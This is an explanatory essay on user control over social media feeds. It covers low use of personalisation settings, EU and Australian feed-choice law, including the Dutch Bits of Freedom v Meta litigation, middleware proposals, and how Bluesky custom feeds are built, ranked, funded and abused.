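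The other explanation is that the tools are hidden or weak. In a survey of 300 American adults for the 2023 YouTube audit, 44 percent didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Among those who did, about 83 percent had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or nearly half of everyone surveyed. Respondents rated the button's effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5. People may exaggerate how often they use a button, but the gap between nearly half and 2 percent is too large to dismiss. It suggests many people will use a simple control if they know about it and it deals with something that annoys them.

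Companies can have reasons to keep a tool weak. Chapman and Steinberg report that TikTok's leadership set a "guardrail" that at first barred new screen-time tools from reducing use of the app by more than 5 percent. A tool that helped many people cut down substantially would have broken that limit. Topic controls don't create this conflict if they make a feed more engaging, so companies may promote them more. Low use of one kind of control therefore can't be taken as evidence about every kind.

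Low use doesn't always mean low demand. Suppose 10 percent of an app's users badly want to stop seeing a topic, and 2 percent of all users succeed by using a setting. The setting works for one in five of the people who need it, which is poor but far from worthless. The company would have to ask the rest whether they knew about the setting, tried it or gave up on it.

Making Your Algorithm easier to reach could help Instagram distinguish between the explanations for low use. The prototypes Mosseri showed in June include a pull-down gesture in the main feed and buttons under each Reel. Instagram could give these to a random group of users and leave everyone else with the existing menu. If use rose from 2 to 20 percent, a large part of the problem would have been that the settings were hard to find. If people tried the new buttons once and never used them again, the company would still need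 to check whether they were satisfied or had noticed no difference.

Even a well-designed setting doesn't help people who never use it. Trattner argues that better controls can't replace safe defaults for them. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend offering complete, permanent resets and giving users' feedback swift, direct and lasting effects. Trattner would apply the same concern for lasting effects to users of all ages.

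## The right to switch personalised recommendations off

A company that earns money from attention has little reason to promote a setting that shortens visits, so some governments now require companies to offer one. Since 2023, very large platforms in the European Union have had to offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Australia's Parliament passed a law on feed choice on 25 November 2026.

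People often describe such laws as letting users "turn off the algorithm", but that phrase can refer to any of four rules:

1. The platform has to offer a feed without personalised recommendations.
2. People have to be able to find that feed easily, and the app has to remember that they chose it.
3. The platform has to ask people which feed they want.
4. Personalisation has to start switched off.

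### How the rule changes the result

Suppose 100 people use an app. Forty prefer posts from accounts they follow, and 60 prefer personalised recommendations. If the law requires only that an option exists, the company can put it three menus deep and reset it after every visit. Perhaps four of the 40 find it, and they select it again on half their visits. If the setting is prominent and lasts, suppose that 40 percent of the people who dislike their current feed change it.

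| What the law requires | What people do | Average number on the following feed |
|---|---|---|
| An option | 4 of the 40 find it and use it half the time | 2 |
| An option that is easy to find and lasts | 16 of the 40 switch to it | 16 |
| A question to every user | Everyone answers according to their wishes | 40 |
| Personalisation off at the start | 24 of the 60 turn it on | 76 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how use of the following feed could range from 2 to 76 percent without anyone changing their mind. If *w* is the share of people who want the following feed and *s* is the share who will change a prominent setting they dislike, then

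use when personalisation starts on = *w* × *s*

use when personalisation starts off = 1 − (1 − *w*) × *s*

The difference between the two is 1 − *s*, the share of people who leave their settings alone (here 60 percent), whatever the value of *w*. A company therefore can't cite low use of an optional feed as proof that people like personalisation, nor can campaigners cite high use of a compulsory starting feed as proof that they don't.

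A law that makes platforms ask every user still needs a default, because some people will close the question without answering. In the six-country survey on personalisation, about a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know". If a quarter of each group in the example closed the question, 30 people would choose the following feed and 45 would choose recommendations. The following feed would end up with 30 users if closing the question left personalisation on, and 55 if it turned personalisation off.

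### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, deals with feeds mainly in three articles. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by small firms, to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Platforms that offer several ranking options must also let people switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the app that shows the ranked content. Article 38 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommendation system, at least one option that doesn't use profiling. Article 25 bans "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people or seriously impair their ability to choose freely.

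Together, the articles require platforms to offer a feed option without profiling and make it easy to access. They don't expressly require an app to remember the user's choice, which became the main issue in the first court case about the articles. They also don't require platforms to ask people which feed they want or to turn profiling off by default.

Slightly earlier, in March 2022, China began requiring recommendation services to offer either an option that doesn't target people's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendations off.

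### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed, but it wasn't prominent, and the apps returned to the profiled feed after the user closed them (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). In April 2025 the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Bits of Freedom also asked Meta to respect users' choices. When Meta refused and talks failed, Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam that September, using a fast procedure for urgent cases because the Netherlands would hold a parliamentary election on 29 October.

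The District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta on 2 October. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, the court reasoned that users select the non-profiled feed deliberately, and that the app may not treat moving to another part of the app as a deliberate reversal of that choice. The court held that making people choose "again and again" leads to choice fatigue and infringes their autonomy. It therefore treated the reset as a breach of Article 25 as well as Article 27.

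Meta had two weeks to make two changes for Dutch users. The apps and websites had to keep a user's choice of feed when the user moved between sections or closed and reopened the service. Meta also had to make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible on Instagram's Android home page, on Facebook's home page and in the Reels (short video) section of both services. It would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for every day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

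Meta argued that any order should end after the election, when the matter would no longer be urgent. It also said the changes were radical and would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri concludes that Meta didn't intend to comply, since the order would have expired before the company could carry it out. That infers a lot from two defences that lawyers might well offer as alternatives, but Meta's estimate looks inflated, since the company made the changes for most users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

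Meta also argued that the issue was for the European Commission and European regulators to decide, not national courts. Fabbri considers this legally unsound, because private lawsuits are one of the ways to enforce the Act. The argument has some practical force, though, since a ruling in one country can leave the same app working differently in different countries. The Commission could prevent this by publishing an interpretation of Article 27, which it had not done when Fabbri wrote.

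The changes came too late for the election that had made the case urgent. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta withdrew its more fundamental objections shortly before the hearing on 26 January, so the appeal judges no longer had to decide whether Facebook and Instagram had broken the law. The company said it still disagreed with the finding that they had, and would contest it in full proceedings.

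On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) held that the case was still urgent after the election because it concerned a continuing violation and people's freedom to gather information. The court doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach in 100 days at €100,000 a day. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million, which would have taken almost three years to reach.

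The judges sided with Meta on the small question of whether the other feed was easy to find on Instagram's iPhone home page, where a "v" beside "For You" opens a menu containing it. Bits of Freedom thought this wasn't clear enough, but the court found it plausible that people would recognise a downward arrow. A test with a few hundred users could have answered the question better than either side's intuition.

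Bits of Freedom also made a more serious complaint, that people who chose the non-profiled feed got an interface without some essential functions. The appeal court didn't rule on it because Bits of Freedom hadn't attached a specific claim to it. A company could therefore obey the order and still discourage people from using the non-profiled feed by making it worse. None of the four rules prevents this unless the law also sets standards for that feed.

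Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May that Meta had then taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. That court reviews whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and doesn't reassess the substance of the case. It had not ruled by late July. Fabbri writes that if Meta wins, Dutch users may go back to the same version of the feed as the rest of the EU.

### How many people choose the other feed

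Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the control that the Act promises them. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into how often people use options such as switching to a feed without profiling. The Commission seems to have lacked good figures on this two years after the largest platforms had to start offering such feeds.

Older figures from Twitter, now X, suggest that the placement of the switch could affect how many people use it. Very few people opted out of the ranked timeline in 2016, when the switch was in the settings, but about a quarter of the participants in the 2023 X experiment were already using the "Following" tab at the top of the screen. The groups and the feeds differed, but the large gap is consistent with many people wanting a following feed and few being willing to search for it.

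The Dutch case allows a better test. Since January, people in the Netherlands have been able to make a lasting choice of feed, which people in Belgium apparently cannot. Meta could compare use of the chronological feed in the two countries before and after the change. It also kept about 4 percent of users on the old interface until mid-March while it dealt with bugs. If Meta picked those users at random, it has already run a ten-week experiment on what happens when an app remembers people's choices.

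### Australia's "My Feed, My Way"

Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act requires online services, including games and AI chatbots, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm instead of waiting for complaints about individual posts. The part about feed choice is called "My Feed, My Way". Under the plan that the Prime Minister published on 8 September, platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. Users can opt in to personalised recommendations, or opt out and see the friends and creators they follow.

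Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised people over 16 "genuine and enduring choice", according to Michigan Public's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026). If the final rules keep that promise, platforms will have to let people switch personalised recommendations off, ask them whether they want to, and remember their answer. That would go further than European law, but platforms could still turn personalisation on by default.

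Children under 16 don't get the choice because Australia has barred them from having social media accounts since December 2025. A 15-year-old who gave a false age would presumably see the same prompt as an adult. The Act also requires services to guard everyone under 18 against harmful design features, such as those that encourage compulsive use.

Parliament left many of the details to the communications minister, Anika Wells. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that the minister can specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls must work, and that the department has been consulting on those rules. Wells pointed out in September that the Senate can strike the rules down. The government has announced a 12-month transition for the wider duty of care, so users did not get the new control on the day of the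 vote.

Those rules will determine how useful the prompt is. If platforms can write it themselves, they could offer a choice between "posts picked for you" and "a limited feed", and many people would avoid the second without knowing what it was. Rintoul reported in *Social media laws* that Wells said people would be able to make the choice "over and over". Being able to change one's mind is helpful, but an app that repeated the question every week until people accepted recommendations would wear them down, much as Meta's resetting feed did. Under European law, the Commission can issue guidance on repeated pop-ups about a choice someone has already made.

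The timing of the prompt matters too, because a user's following feed is empty at sign-up. Platforms could ask again after a few weeks, once new users have followed some accounts.

### Two meanings of "not personalised"

Europe and Australia also differ in how they treat feeds for people who opt out, as European law limits the data that a feed may use, whereas Australia's plan limits the accounts that posts may come from. According to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*, TikTok announced in 2023 that its European feeds without personalisation would show popular local and global videos. Such a feed is full of strangers' posts, but the selection doesn't depend on what the viewer has watched.

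GeekRadar notes that the second option in Australia determines whose posts appear but not how the service orders them. Rintoul described that option as chronological, but the government's announcement doesn't mention the order of posts. The table compares four feeds based on GeekRadar's reading.

| Feed | Avoids profiling, as Europe requires | Limited to followed accounts, as Australia plans |
|---|---|---|
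| Followed accounts, newest first | Yes | Yes |
| Followed accounts, ordered by predicted reaction | No | Yes |
| Popular videos, the same for everyone in a country | Yes | No |
| "For You" | No | No |

The Australian plan would better suit people who mainly want friends' posts, and the European one would better suit those who mainly want a feed that doesn't learn from their behaviour. A chronological feed of followed accounts satisfies both groups, so the minister could meet both needs by requiring chronological order, at least as an option.

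A platform can collect data about its users whether or not their feeds are personalised. An expert quoted in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* warned that people can opt out of the feed but not of being profiled. If someone returns to personalised recommendations after a year, the platform may have a year of new data about their behaviour to use. Some people would find that convenient, but anyone who opted out for privacy would have gained much less of it than they probably expected.

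### Penalties and the right to sue

The September draft set a maximum penalty of A$109.2 million. The government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate, so it agreed to higher penalties and a right for people to sue. The bill then passed the Senate by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

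The maximum penalty for a breach of the duty is now A$109.2 million or 5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The percentage is greater for any company with turnover above A$2.184 billion. For a company with turnover of A$200 billion, the maximum would be A$10 billion, about 92 times the amount in the draft. A court decides the actual penalty. In *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, Stan (2026) reports Wells' observation that European courts tend to impose only part of the maximum.

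Individuals and groups will also be able to sue platforms that breach the duty. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) quotes the legal academic Tina Popa, who presents this as a clearer way for people to seek compensation for harm. It may not help much with feed choice, since someone whose app keeps returning to recommendations would struggle to put a price on the annoyance. Bits of Freedom avoided this problem by asking the Dutch court to order changes to the apps rather than compensation for users. Australians may find the external complaints body that the law also creates more useful for complaints about a resetting feed.

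### Should personalisation start switched off?

The Greens and safety campaigners wanted personalised feeds to stay off until people turned them on. The news site Nukta lists the advocacy group Teach Us Consent as a supporter. The Macquarie expert argued that "a toggle most people will never find is not a real control" and that the safer setting should be the default. The Senate deal gave the Greens higher penalties and the right to sue, but it did not require personalised feeds to be off by default. The Greens had sometimes asked for less in their own slogans. In *Greens to take on big tech as Government’s social media ban fails*, the party promised people "the power to switch off the algorithmic feed", which any of the four rules would provide.

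Wells accepts that many Australians enjoy the algorithm or find it useful, and expects many to choose it. In a transcript published by the Department of Infrastructure, she said the decision should be "their choice, not big tech's choice". The prompt would offer users both feeds. *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (Information Age, 2026) describes the law's "user empowerment tools". In September the government declined to call its model either opt-in or opt-out, Information Age reported at the time.

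Companies' incentives are a good argument for the Greens' position. The example at the start assumed that people are equally likely to change a setting in either direction, but companies would work much harder to get people to turn personalisation on than off. Suppose a company advertises the switch so well that 54 of the 60 people who want recommendations turn them on. That leaves 46 people on the following feed, close to the 40 who want it. When personalisation starts on and the company has no reason to mention the alternative, only 16 people use the following feed. Starting with personalisation off could therefore match people's wishes better, because companies would have a strong incentive to tell them about the other option.

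The risk is that the company could go beyond informing people and nag the 40 who prefer the following feed until many gave in, or make that feed dull on purpose. Newcomers would open the app to an empty screen, and creators without an established audience would lose much of their reach at once. A change on that scale could affect how much everyone posts, which the experiments on individuals didn't measure. Mosseri's warning about falling engagement is more relevant here than to a choice each person makes separately.

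The following feed is also not as clearly safer as campaigners suggest. The public health researcher Brooke Nickel, quoted by Scimex, welcomed feed choice as a way to protect people from repeated exposure to misleading health claims. It might protect someone whose feed is full of strangers selling supplements, but it would do little for someone who follows those sellers. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, the chronological feed contained more posts from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic feed. Respecting people's wishes is a more convincing reason to turn personalisation off by default than protecting their health.

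A fair prompt lets people say which feed they want instead of relying on their inertia, but it does not show what users want if they close it without choosing. If existing users close it, keeping the feed they had is defensible, provided the other option stays easy to find. New users have no earlier feed to keep, so the minister will have to decide which one they get if they don't choose.

In 2024, the American states of New York and California took a stricter approach for under-18s, passing laws that restrict personalised "addictive feeds" unless a parent consents. These laws don't give the child the choice, and they depend on platforms knowing users' ages. NetChoice, an industry group, sued to block California's law, arguing that it violated the constitutional right to free speech.

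### The free-speech objection

Opponents of the Australian law made similar complaints. Angus Taylor, the leader of the opposition, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador, David Brat, said that vaguely defined harms and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Pauline Hanson, the leader of the right-wing party One Nation, accused the government of copying China's Communist Party.

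These objections mostly concern the duty to reduce harmful content. A platform that faces a penalty of billions for failing to prevent a loosely defined harm may well remove more posts than it needs to. Feed choice, by contrast, removes nothing from the platform, and people who want to see strangers' posts can keep their recommendations on or search for those posts. China has both an off switch for recommendations and severe censorship, but the off switch doesn't cause the censorship.

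In a September submission quoted by Smalley (2026) in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, American officials criticised possible mandates for "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems". The government's announced plan includes neither, since people can keep their recommendations. But the opposition has a point about how much the Act leaves to the minister. A future minister might try to write stricter rules, and the main check would be the Senate's power to reject them. Parliament could have avoided much of this argument by putting the prompt and its two options in the Act.

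A platform can also argue that choosing and arranging posts is a form of speech, like laying out a newspaper's front page. This argument is stronger against banning personalised feeds than against letting people decline them, because a newspaper has no right to make anyone read its front page. Albanese made a related point when he said that Australians could now decide for themselves what they see, "rather than someone in the United States deciding".

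People's freedom to gather information also supported the Dutch case against Meta. The courts treated control over a feed as part of that freedom, which matters particularly before an election. Australia's law gives less support to that argument. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) noted that the draft defined a safe online environment in terms of harmful content and conduct, and was unlikely to cover risks to democracy or media freedom, which are central to the European Act.

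Both laws still leave the platform in control of every feed on offer. Someone who dislikes Instagram's recommendations but finds a following feed too sparse can only choose between the two. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, calls an off switch a sensible start and suggests that people could choose among several feeds for different purposes, including some from news organisations, universities and communities.

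## Feeds run by someone other than the platform

On most platforms, a newspaper or university can't create a feed for people to choose, because a single company stores the posts, selects them and displays them in its own app. Proposals to split up these jobs are older than the recent laws on feed choice.

*Protocols, Not Platforms*, a 2019 essay by the technology writer Mike Masnick for the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes that social media return to the protocols of the early internet. A protocol is a set of technical rules that anyone's software can follow, and both the web and Usenet, a system of discussion groups, ran on protocols. Masnick wanted competing companies to filter and rank the same posts in their own ways, though he accepted that the single owner of a private platform can make money from it and release new features quickly. That December Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's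 chief executive, cited the essay when he announced Bluesky, an independent team that would explore rebuilding Twitter as a protocol, as Masnick (2019) described in the magazine *Reason*.

A year later the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and five co-authors proposed "middleware", software from outside companies that would sit between a platform and its users. Facebook, for example, would still store posts, but users would choose which of several competing firms filtered and ordered them. Stanford HAI quotes Fukuyama as saying that big corporations have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide which information to amplify. ProMarket (2020) reported that he thought middleware would work better than antitrust remedies. His plan depends on existing platforms giving outside companies access, whereas a new network can adopt Masnick's from the start.

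Several critics argued that middleware would not curb toxic content and might even increase it. Fukuyama (2021) replied in *The Future of Platform Power* that middleware was mainly meant to reduce the platforms' power over political speech. A fact-checking group and a conspiracy theorist could both offer a feed under this plan, so it may well disperse that power without making anyone's feed more accurate. Tech Policy Press' *Progress Toward Re-Architecting Social Media to Serve Society* lists experts' more practical doubts, including who would pay, what would happen to privacy and whether the technology would work. Bluesky has since provided some evidence on all three.

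### How a custom feed works on Bluesky

Bluesky became a separate company and opened its app to invited users in February 2023. Later that year it began to let anyone write a feed for other people to use. Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues (2024), in *Bluesky and the AT Protocol*, most of whom worked at the company, explain the design. A post reaches the reader of a custom feed in six steps:

1. Someone publishes a post. A personal data server stores it in that person's public record, along with their likes and follows.
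2. A program called a relay collects new records from all these servers into one live stream, the "firehose".
3. A feed generator, which anyone can run, reads the stream and saves the addresses of posts that fit its rule.
4. When a reader opens the feed, a service called the App View asks the generator for a list.
5. The generator returns post addresses in the order it has chosen.
6. The App View fetches the posts, applies moderation and sends the result to the reader's app.

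The feed generator never sends text or pictures, so it can't alter a post. It can recommend a post that Bluesky has removed, but Bluesky's App View won't display it. Otherwise Bluesky places no limits on the list of posts. A custom feed looks like any other tab in the app.

A basic feed generator is a small program. AT Protocol's official tutorial, *Write a Custom Feed*, builds one in a single file. The program scans the stream of posts for words such as goblins, wizards or chaos, keeps the latest 1,000 matches and returns them newest first. According to AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, most generators can delete anything older than 48 hours. Many feed creators don't write any code, because tools such as SkyFeed and Graze build and host feeds for them.

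### A feed for birdwatchers

A birdwatching club that wants its own feed must first decide which posts are about birds. A search for "heron" works well, but "crane" also returns posts about building sites, and "swift" returns posts about Taylor Swift. longform.social's *Building a Custom Bluesky Feed, Part 1* describes the same problem with a triathlon feed, whose two search terms let in many irrelevant posts and missed many relevant ones. The club could exclude certain words, or accept posts only from a list of known birdwatchers.

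The club then has to order the posts. Newest first would bury a superb photo within hours on a busy day, while most-liked first would leave last week's favourites at the top. A common compromise divides likes by a penalty for age:

score = likes ÷ (hours since posting + 2)^1.5

The 2 stops a brand-new post from getting an enormous score for a single like. The exponent, 1.5, sets how quickly a post's score falls as it ages. The table shows three invented posts with this exponent and two others.

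| Post | Likes | Age | Score with exponent 1 | Score with exponent 1.5 | Score with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingfisher photo | 40 | 6 hours | 5.00 | 1.77 | 0.63 |
| "What bird is this?" | 5 | 1 hour | 1.67 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Owl video | 200 | 30 hours | 6.25 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

With an exponent of 1.5, the kingfisher comes first, then the owl, then the question. A chronological feed would put the question first and the owl last. The owl would come first with an exponent of 1 and last with an exponent of 2. Like X's weights, the numbers reflect a judgement, but here the club makes it, and members who disagree can copy the feed and change the exponent.

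The order also changes over time. If none of the posts gets another like in the next six hours, the kingfisher's score falls to 0.76 and the owl's to 0.85, so the owl moves ahead. The question would need 24 likes by then to overtake both.

### What a custom feed can learn about its readers

Every reader of the club's feed sees the same list. To personalise it, the club could double the score of posts by people the reader follows. If the reader follows the person who asked about the mystery bird, the question moves to the top with a score of 1.92. The generator can do this because follows are public and the App View's request identifies the reader.

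*Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes a feed that collects posts about academic papers from the accounts each reader follows and shows them newest first. A post qualifies if it links to a site that hosts papers or contains at least three relevant keywords. Between March and September 2025, the feed averaged 1,029 readers a day. About half of those who got through the introductory notices barely returned after the first week, but most of the others were still using it 16 weeks later almost as often as in their second week.

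Likes allow much finer personalisation. The best-known feed that uses them is For You, which a developer called Spacecowboy runs as a hobby. It finds people who liked the same posts as the reader, then shows what else they have liked recently. Its public test page also has a setting that penalises popular posts by dividing each post's score by a power of its popularity.

Suppose 20 people whose tastes resemble a user's liked a joke, and five of them liked a photo of a rare warbler. The joke has 10,000 likes in total and the photo has 100. If each of these people's likes adds one point, the joke ranks first by 20 to 5. If the feed divides each post's points by the square root of its total likes, the joke scores 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2 and the photo scores 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. The photo then ranks first because liking it reveals more about a person's tastes. This rule ranks posts using people's behaviour without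 training a model, much as Facebook's EdgeRank did.

Custom feeds usually lack information about viewing time. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a tool developer complains that Bluesky's own recommended feed, Discover, can use clicks and views that outsiders can't. Bluesky now sends some of this information to feeds that ask for it, which has narrowed the gap. Graze records whether readers have seen a post, reacted to it or asked for more or less like it, but its published tables have no column for how long they spent on it. Wiggins, who built a feed for one person, makes up for the missing viewing times by treating posts that the feed served but the reader passed over as examples of what to avoid.

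Custom feeds have no data on viewing time, so they are worse at predicting what will hold someone's attention. That isn't always a loss to the reader, because liking a post is more deliberate than pausing on an argument. But likes are public, so people may withhold them from posts they would rather not be seen enjoying. Many people also read without ever liking anything, and a rule based on shared likes has no data on them.

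### How many people use custom feeds

*Bluesky* (2024), an early study of the network, counted 39,639 custom feeds by 18,352 users. Zhou and colleagues found 97,719 feeds in January 2026, roughly two and a half times as many. Registered accounts grew about sevenfold, from about 6 million in July 2024 to over 42 million in January 2026, so the typical newcomer seems less inclined to build a feed than the early enthusiasts were.

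Zhou and colleagues could get further details for 88,302 of the feeds. About 44 percent of these had no likes. The table covers the other 49,069.

| Likes the feed has received | Share of feeds with at least one like |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 77.0% |
| 11 to 100 | 20.2% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 2.5% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.2% (121 feeds) |

The median feed in this group had three likes, and the most-liked had 50,757. Likes are an imperfect measure, since people can use a feed for years without liking it, or like it once and never return. A feed with three likes may also serve a chess club of a dozen members well. Even so, most of the "thousands of feeds" available are tiny, and many appear abandoned.

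Outsiders can't count how many people use only the default feeds, because Bluesky doesn't reveal who has pinned or opened a custom one. Figures for For You, the most popular custom feed, allow a rough estimate. Spacecowboy reported in spring 2026 that about 72,000 people loaded it each day, while about a million people on Bluesky liked at least one post. Its daily audience was therefore equivalent to about 7 percent of daily likers. It was presumably a smaller share of everyone who opened the app, since many people read without liking anything. Other custom feeds add to the total, but nobody knows by how much, because their readers overlap.

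Bluesky's default feeds are Discover and a chronological feed of followed accounts. When Bluesky added Discover, it observed that "defaults are still powerful" (*Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds*). Creators told Zhou and colleagues that new users often don't know custom feeds exist. One said that a new account sees the same top feeds as two years ago, all in English and often about the United States. Perez (2026) reported in *Bluesky teases 2026 roadmap* that improving Discover was near the top of the company's plans for 2026. Most people on an open network can therefore end up using the company's own feeds, for the same reasons that few people use settings on closed platforms.

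For You had become the most-liked custom feed by the time Zhou and colleagues finished their paper. They take this as a sign that popular feeds on an open network still reproduce the centralised, personalised algorithms of older platforms. That seems too pessimistic. For You is personalised like those algorithms, but its rule fits in one sentence, nobody sells advertisements in it, and its readers had to seek it out. They can also leave, which makes it a weaker example of centralisation. Its popularity suggests that many people who chose an alternative to X still wanted personalisation.

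### Blacksky and feeds as communities

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools. They divide creators into those who provide a utility, such as a reliable stream of news, and those who build a community. Twenty of the 24 were community builders. That probably overstates the proportion across the network, since people who maintain a feed every day are easier to recruit than people who made one in 2023 and abandoned it. In two-thirds of all feeds, none of the latest posts (up to 500) came from the feed's creator.

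Blacksky is the best-known community feed. The technologist Rudy Fraser started it in 2023 for Black users of Bluesky. People join by posting a hashtag, after which their posts can appear in the feed. The feed uses a list of members because a keyword search would miss most of their posts, which are about football, work, television and other everyday subjects.

Blacksky also runs its own moderation, so people who understand the community can decide what counts as harassment of its members. This helps because a shared public feed makes members easier for harassers to find. Following accounts alone offers no such protection, so each newcomer would have to block abusers everyone else had already blocked.

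Posts in feeds with an active creator drew a median of about 12 likes, reposts and replies each, compared with fewer than two in other feeds. The creator's efforts may not be the cause of this difference. Zhou and colleagues counted reactions from people who saw a post anywhere on Bluesky, so popular topics would also raise the figure. Creators may also find it easier to stay interested in a feed that is already busy.

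### Who pays

For You costs about $30 a month to run, mostly for electricity to power a gaming computer in Spacecowboy's living room. That is about 40 cents per 1,000 daily readers. A rented server of similar power would cost $245 a month, which is still cheap for 72,000 people. Spacecowboy estimates that the same computer could serve all of Bluesky's active users with a simplified version of the rule.

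Graze has a harder job because it hosts thousands of other people's feeds. It delivered 24.5 billion posts in its first year. Storing and serving them costs about $4,000 a month, and checking every new post against every feed's rules costs considerably more. Some feeds' rules run to more than 50,000 lines, and Graze estimates that it makes around 5 trillion checks in a year.

Technical feasibility therefore looks less doubtful than it did in 2021, at least for a network of Bluesky's size. The doubt about money remains more credible. SkyFeed, which hosts more feeds than any other service, said in March 2026 that it was struggling with its costs. If it closed, thousands of feeds could stop working at once.

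A few feed creators earn money from advertising. The creator of one of the largest news feeds told Zhou and colleagues that it had earned $2,000 to $3,000 in a year, with advertisements making up about 2 percent of posts. Each advertisement carries a hashtag that readers can mute. Another creator doubted that simple feeds could ever charge, since anyone could build the same feed without advertisements. This competition protects readers but leaves most creators without enough income to live on, so the system depends on people who enjoy running feeds. Bluesky could share some of its income with them, although creators who value their independence might not want it to.

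### What the operator of a feed finds out

When someone opens a custom feed, the request includes a signed token that proves who sent it, so the feed's operator can record which accounts visit and how often. If the feed covers a sensitive topic, such as addiction or gay life in a country that punishes it, a list of visitors could be dangerous.

On a closed platform, one company has this information, but on Bluesky it goes to the operator of every feed a person opens, who could be anyone. One tool developer told Zhou and colleagues, "I dislike multiple entities being informed of my actions", and worried that someone would eventually use the data for advertising. The additional signals that help outside feeds compete with Discover make this privacy problem worse.

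Some of the risk is avoidable. The operator of a feed that shows everyone the same posts doesn't need to know who is reading, so the App View could request the list without naming the reader. Operators of personalised feeds do need to know, but they can be open about what data they keep. Paper Skygest shows people a notice about its research on their first five visits and lets them withdraw their data while continuing to use the feed, though other operators don't have to do the same.

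Public likes also raise a privacy problem. The For You test page produces recommendations for any account whose identifier someone types in, so anyone can get an impression of a stranger's tastes in a few seconds. Anyone could already collect the likes, but the page shows how much an open network reveals to people with no special access.

### Spam, harmful feeds and changes of purpose

Open rules attract people who want to exploit them. In the birdwatching feed, if a binocular seller gets ten friends to like an advertisement within an hour, the advertisement scores 1.92 and ranks above the kingfisher post. Keyword feeds are even easier to abuse. One creator described spammers who try to sell things by adding the ten most popular hashtags to every post. The creator responded by removing posts that combine those hashtags with typical sales language.

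The club could also count only likes from its members, or accept posts only from approved accounts. Either rule would keep out most spam, but also some genuine newcomers. Keeping the feed's rules secret would help too, but it would make it harder for readers to check what the feed does. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a feed publish examples of what it includes and excludes, but not the exact keywords. Honest readers would learn most of what they need from the examples, though a determined spammer could probably work out the keywords.

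Feeds designed to cause harm are a harder problem. Bluesky's moderation can remove posts that break its rules, and readers can report a feed, but a feed can do damage using only permitted posts. For example, remarks about skipping lunch may each be harmless where they first appeared but harmful when a feed gathers them for teenagers with eating disorders. The critics of middleware feared roughly this. Closed platforms can have the same problem, since a learned ranking can assemble the same collection without anyone intending it. Open networks make it easier to find out who is responsible, because each feed is tied to a named account.

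Feeds can also change after people have subscribed. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another pointed out that a popular feed could be sold without its readers knowing, and the buyer could then use it to push an agenda. The buyer could influence readers through the order of posts alone. Greenwood and Garg found that readers of Paper Skygest were four times as likely to like a post at the top of the feed as one that never got higher than fifth. The app could reduce the danger with little work by notifying readers when a feed's owner, description or server changes.

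### Dependence on one company's servers

Anyone can write a feed for Bluesky, but the company behind Bluesky runs most of the infrastructure that feeds depend on. In 2024 its servers held 98.9 percent of users' data, according to research cited by Zhou and colleagues. It also operates the main relay, the App View and the official app, so it can decide which feeds newcomers see and could stop displaying a feed.

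Kleppmann and colleagues reply that the network offers "credible exit". People can move their posts, followers and username to another server, and because the records are public, another company can build its own index and carry on. In July 2024, keeping a live copy of everyone's records cost $153 a month, not including the computing needed to build an app on top. If that cost has grown in proportion to registered accounts, it would now be a little over $1,000 a month, which a university or a newspaper could easily afford.

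*The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), a paper about a network for astronomers that uses the same protocol, argues that users could continue on a clone of the app if the company turned against them. It names Blacksky and Eurosky among the groups working to make that possible. Blacksky has built much of the infrastructure itself, including servers that store members' accounts.

Mastodon users can also change servers, but they get a new username and generally leave their old posts behind. People who leave Instagram lose their followers too. Bluesky's arrangement is clearly better than either in principle, but it is unclear whether ordinary users would move. Most people have never thought about which server holds their posts, and they would have to act while the old app still worked for everyone else. Credible exit may restrain the company even if few people use it, provided that a rival service is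 already running when it's needed, since an untested backup would be much less useful.

### Reordering a closed platform from outside

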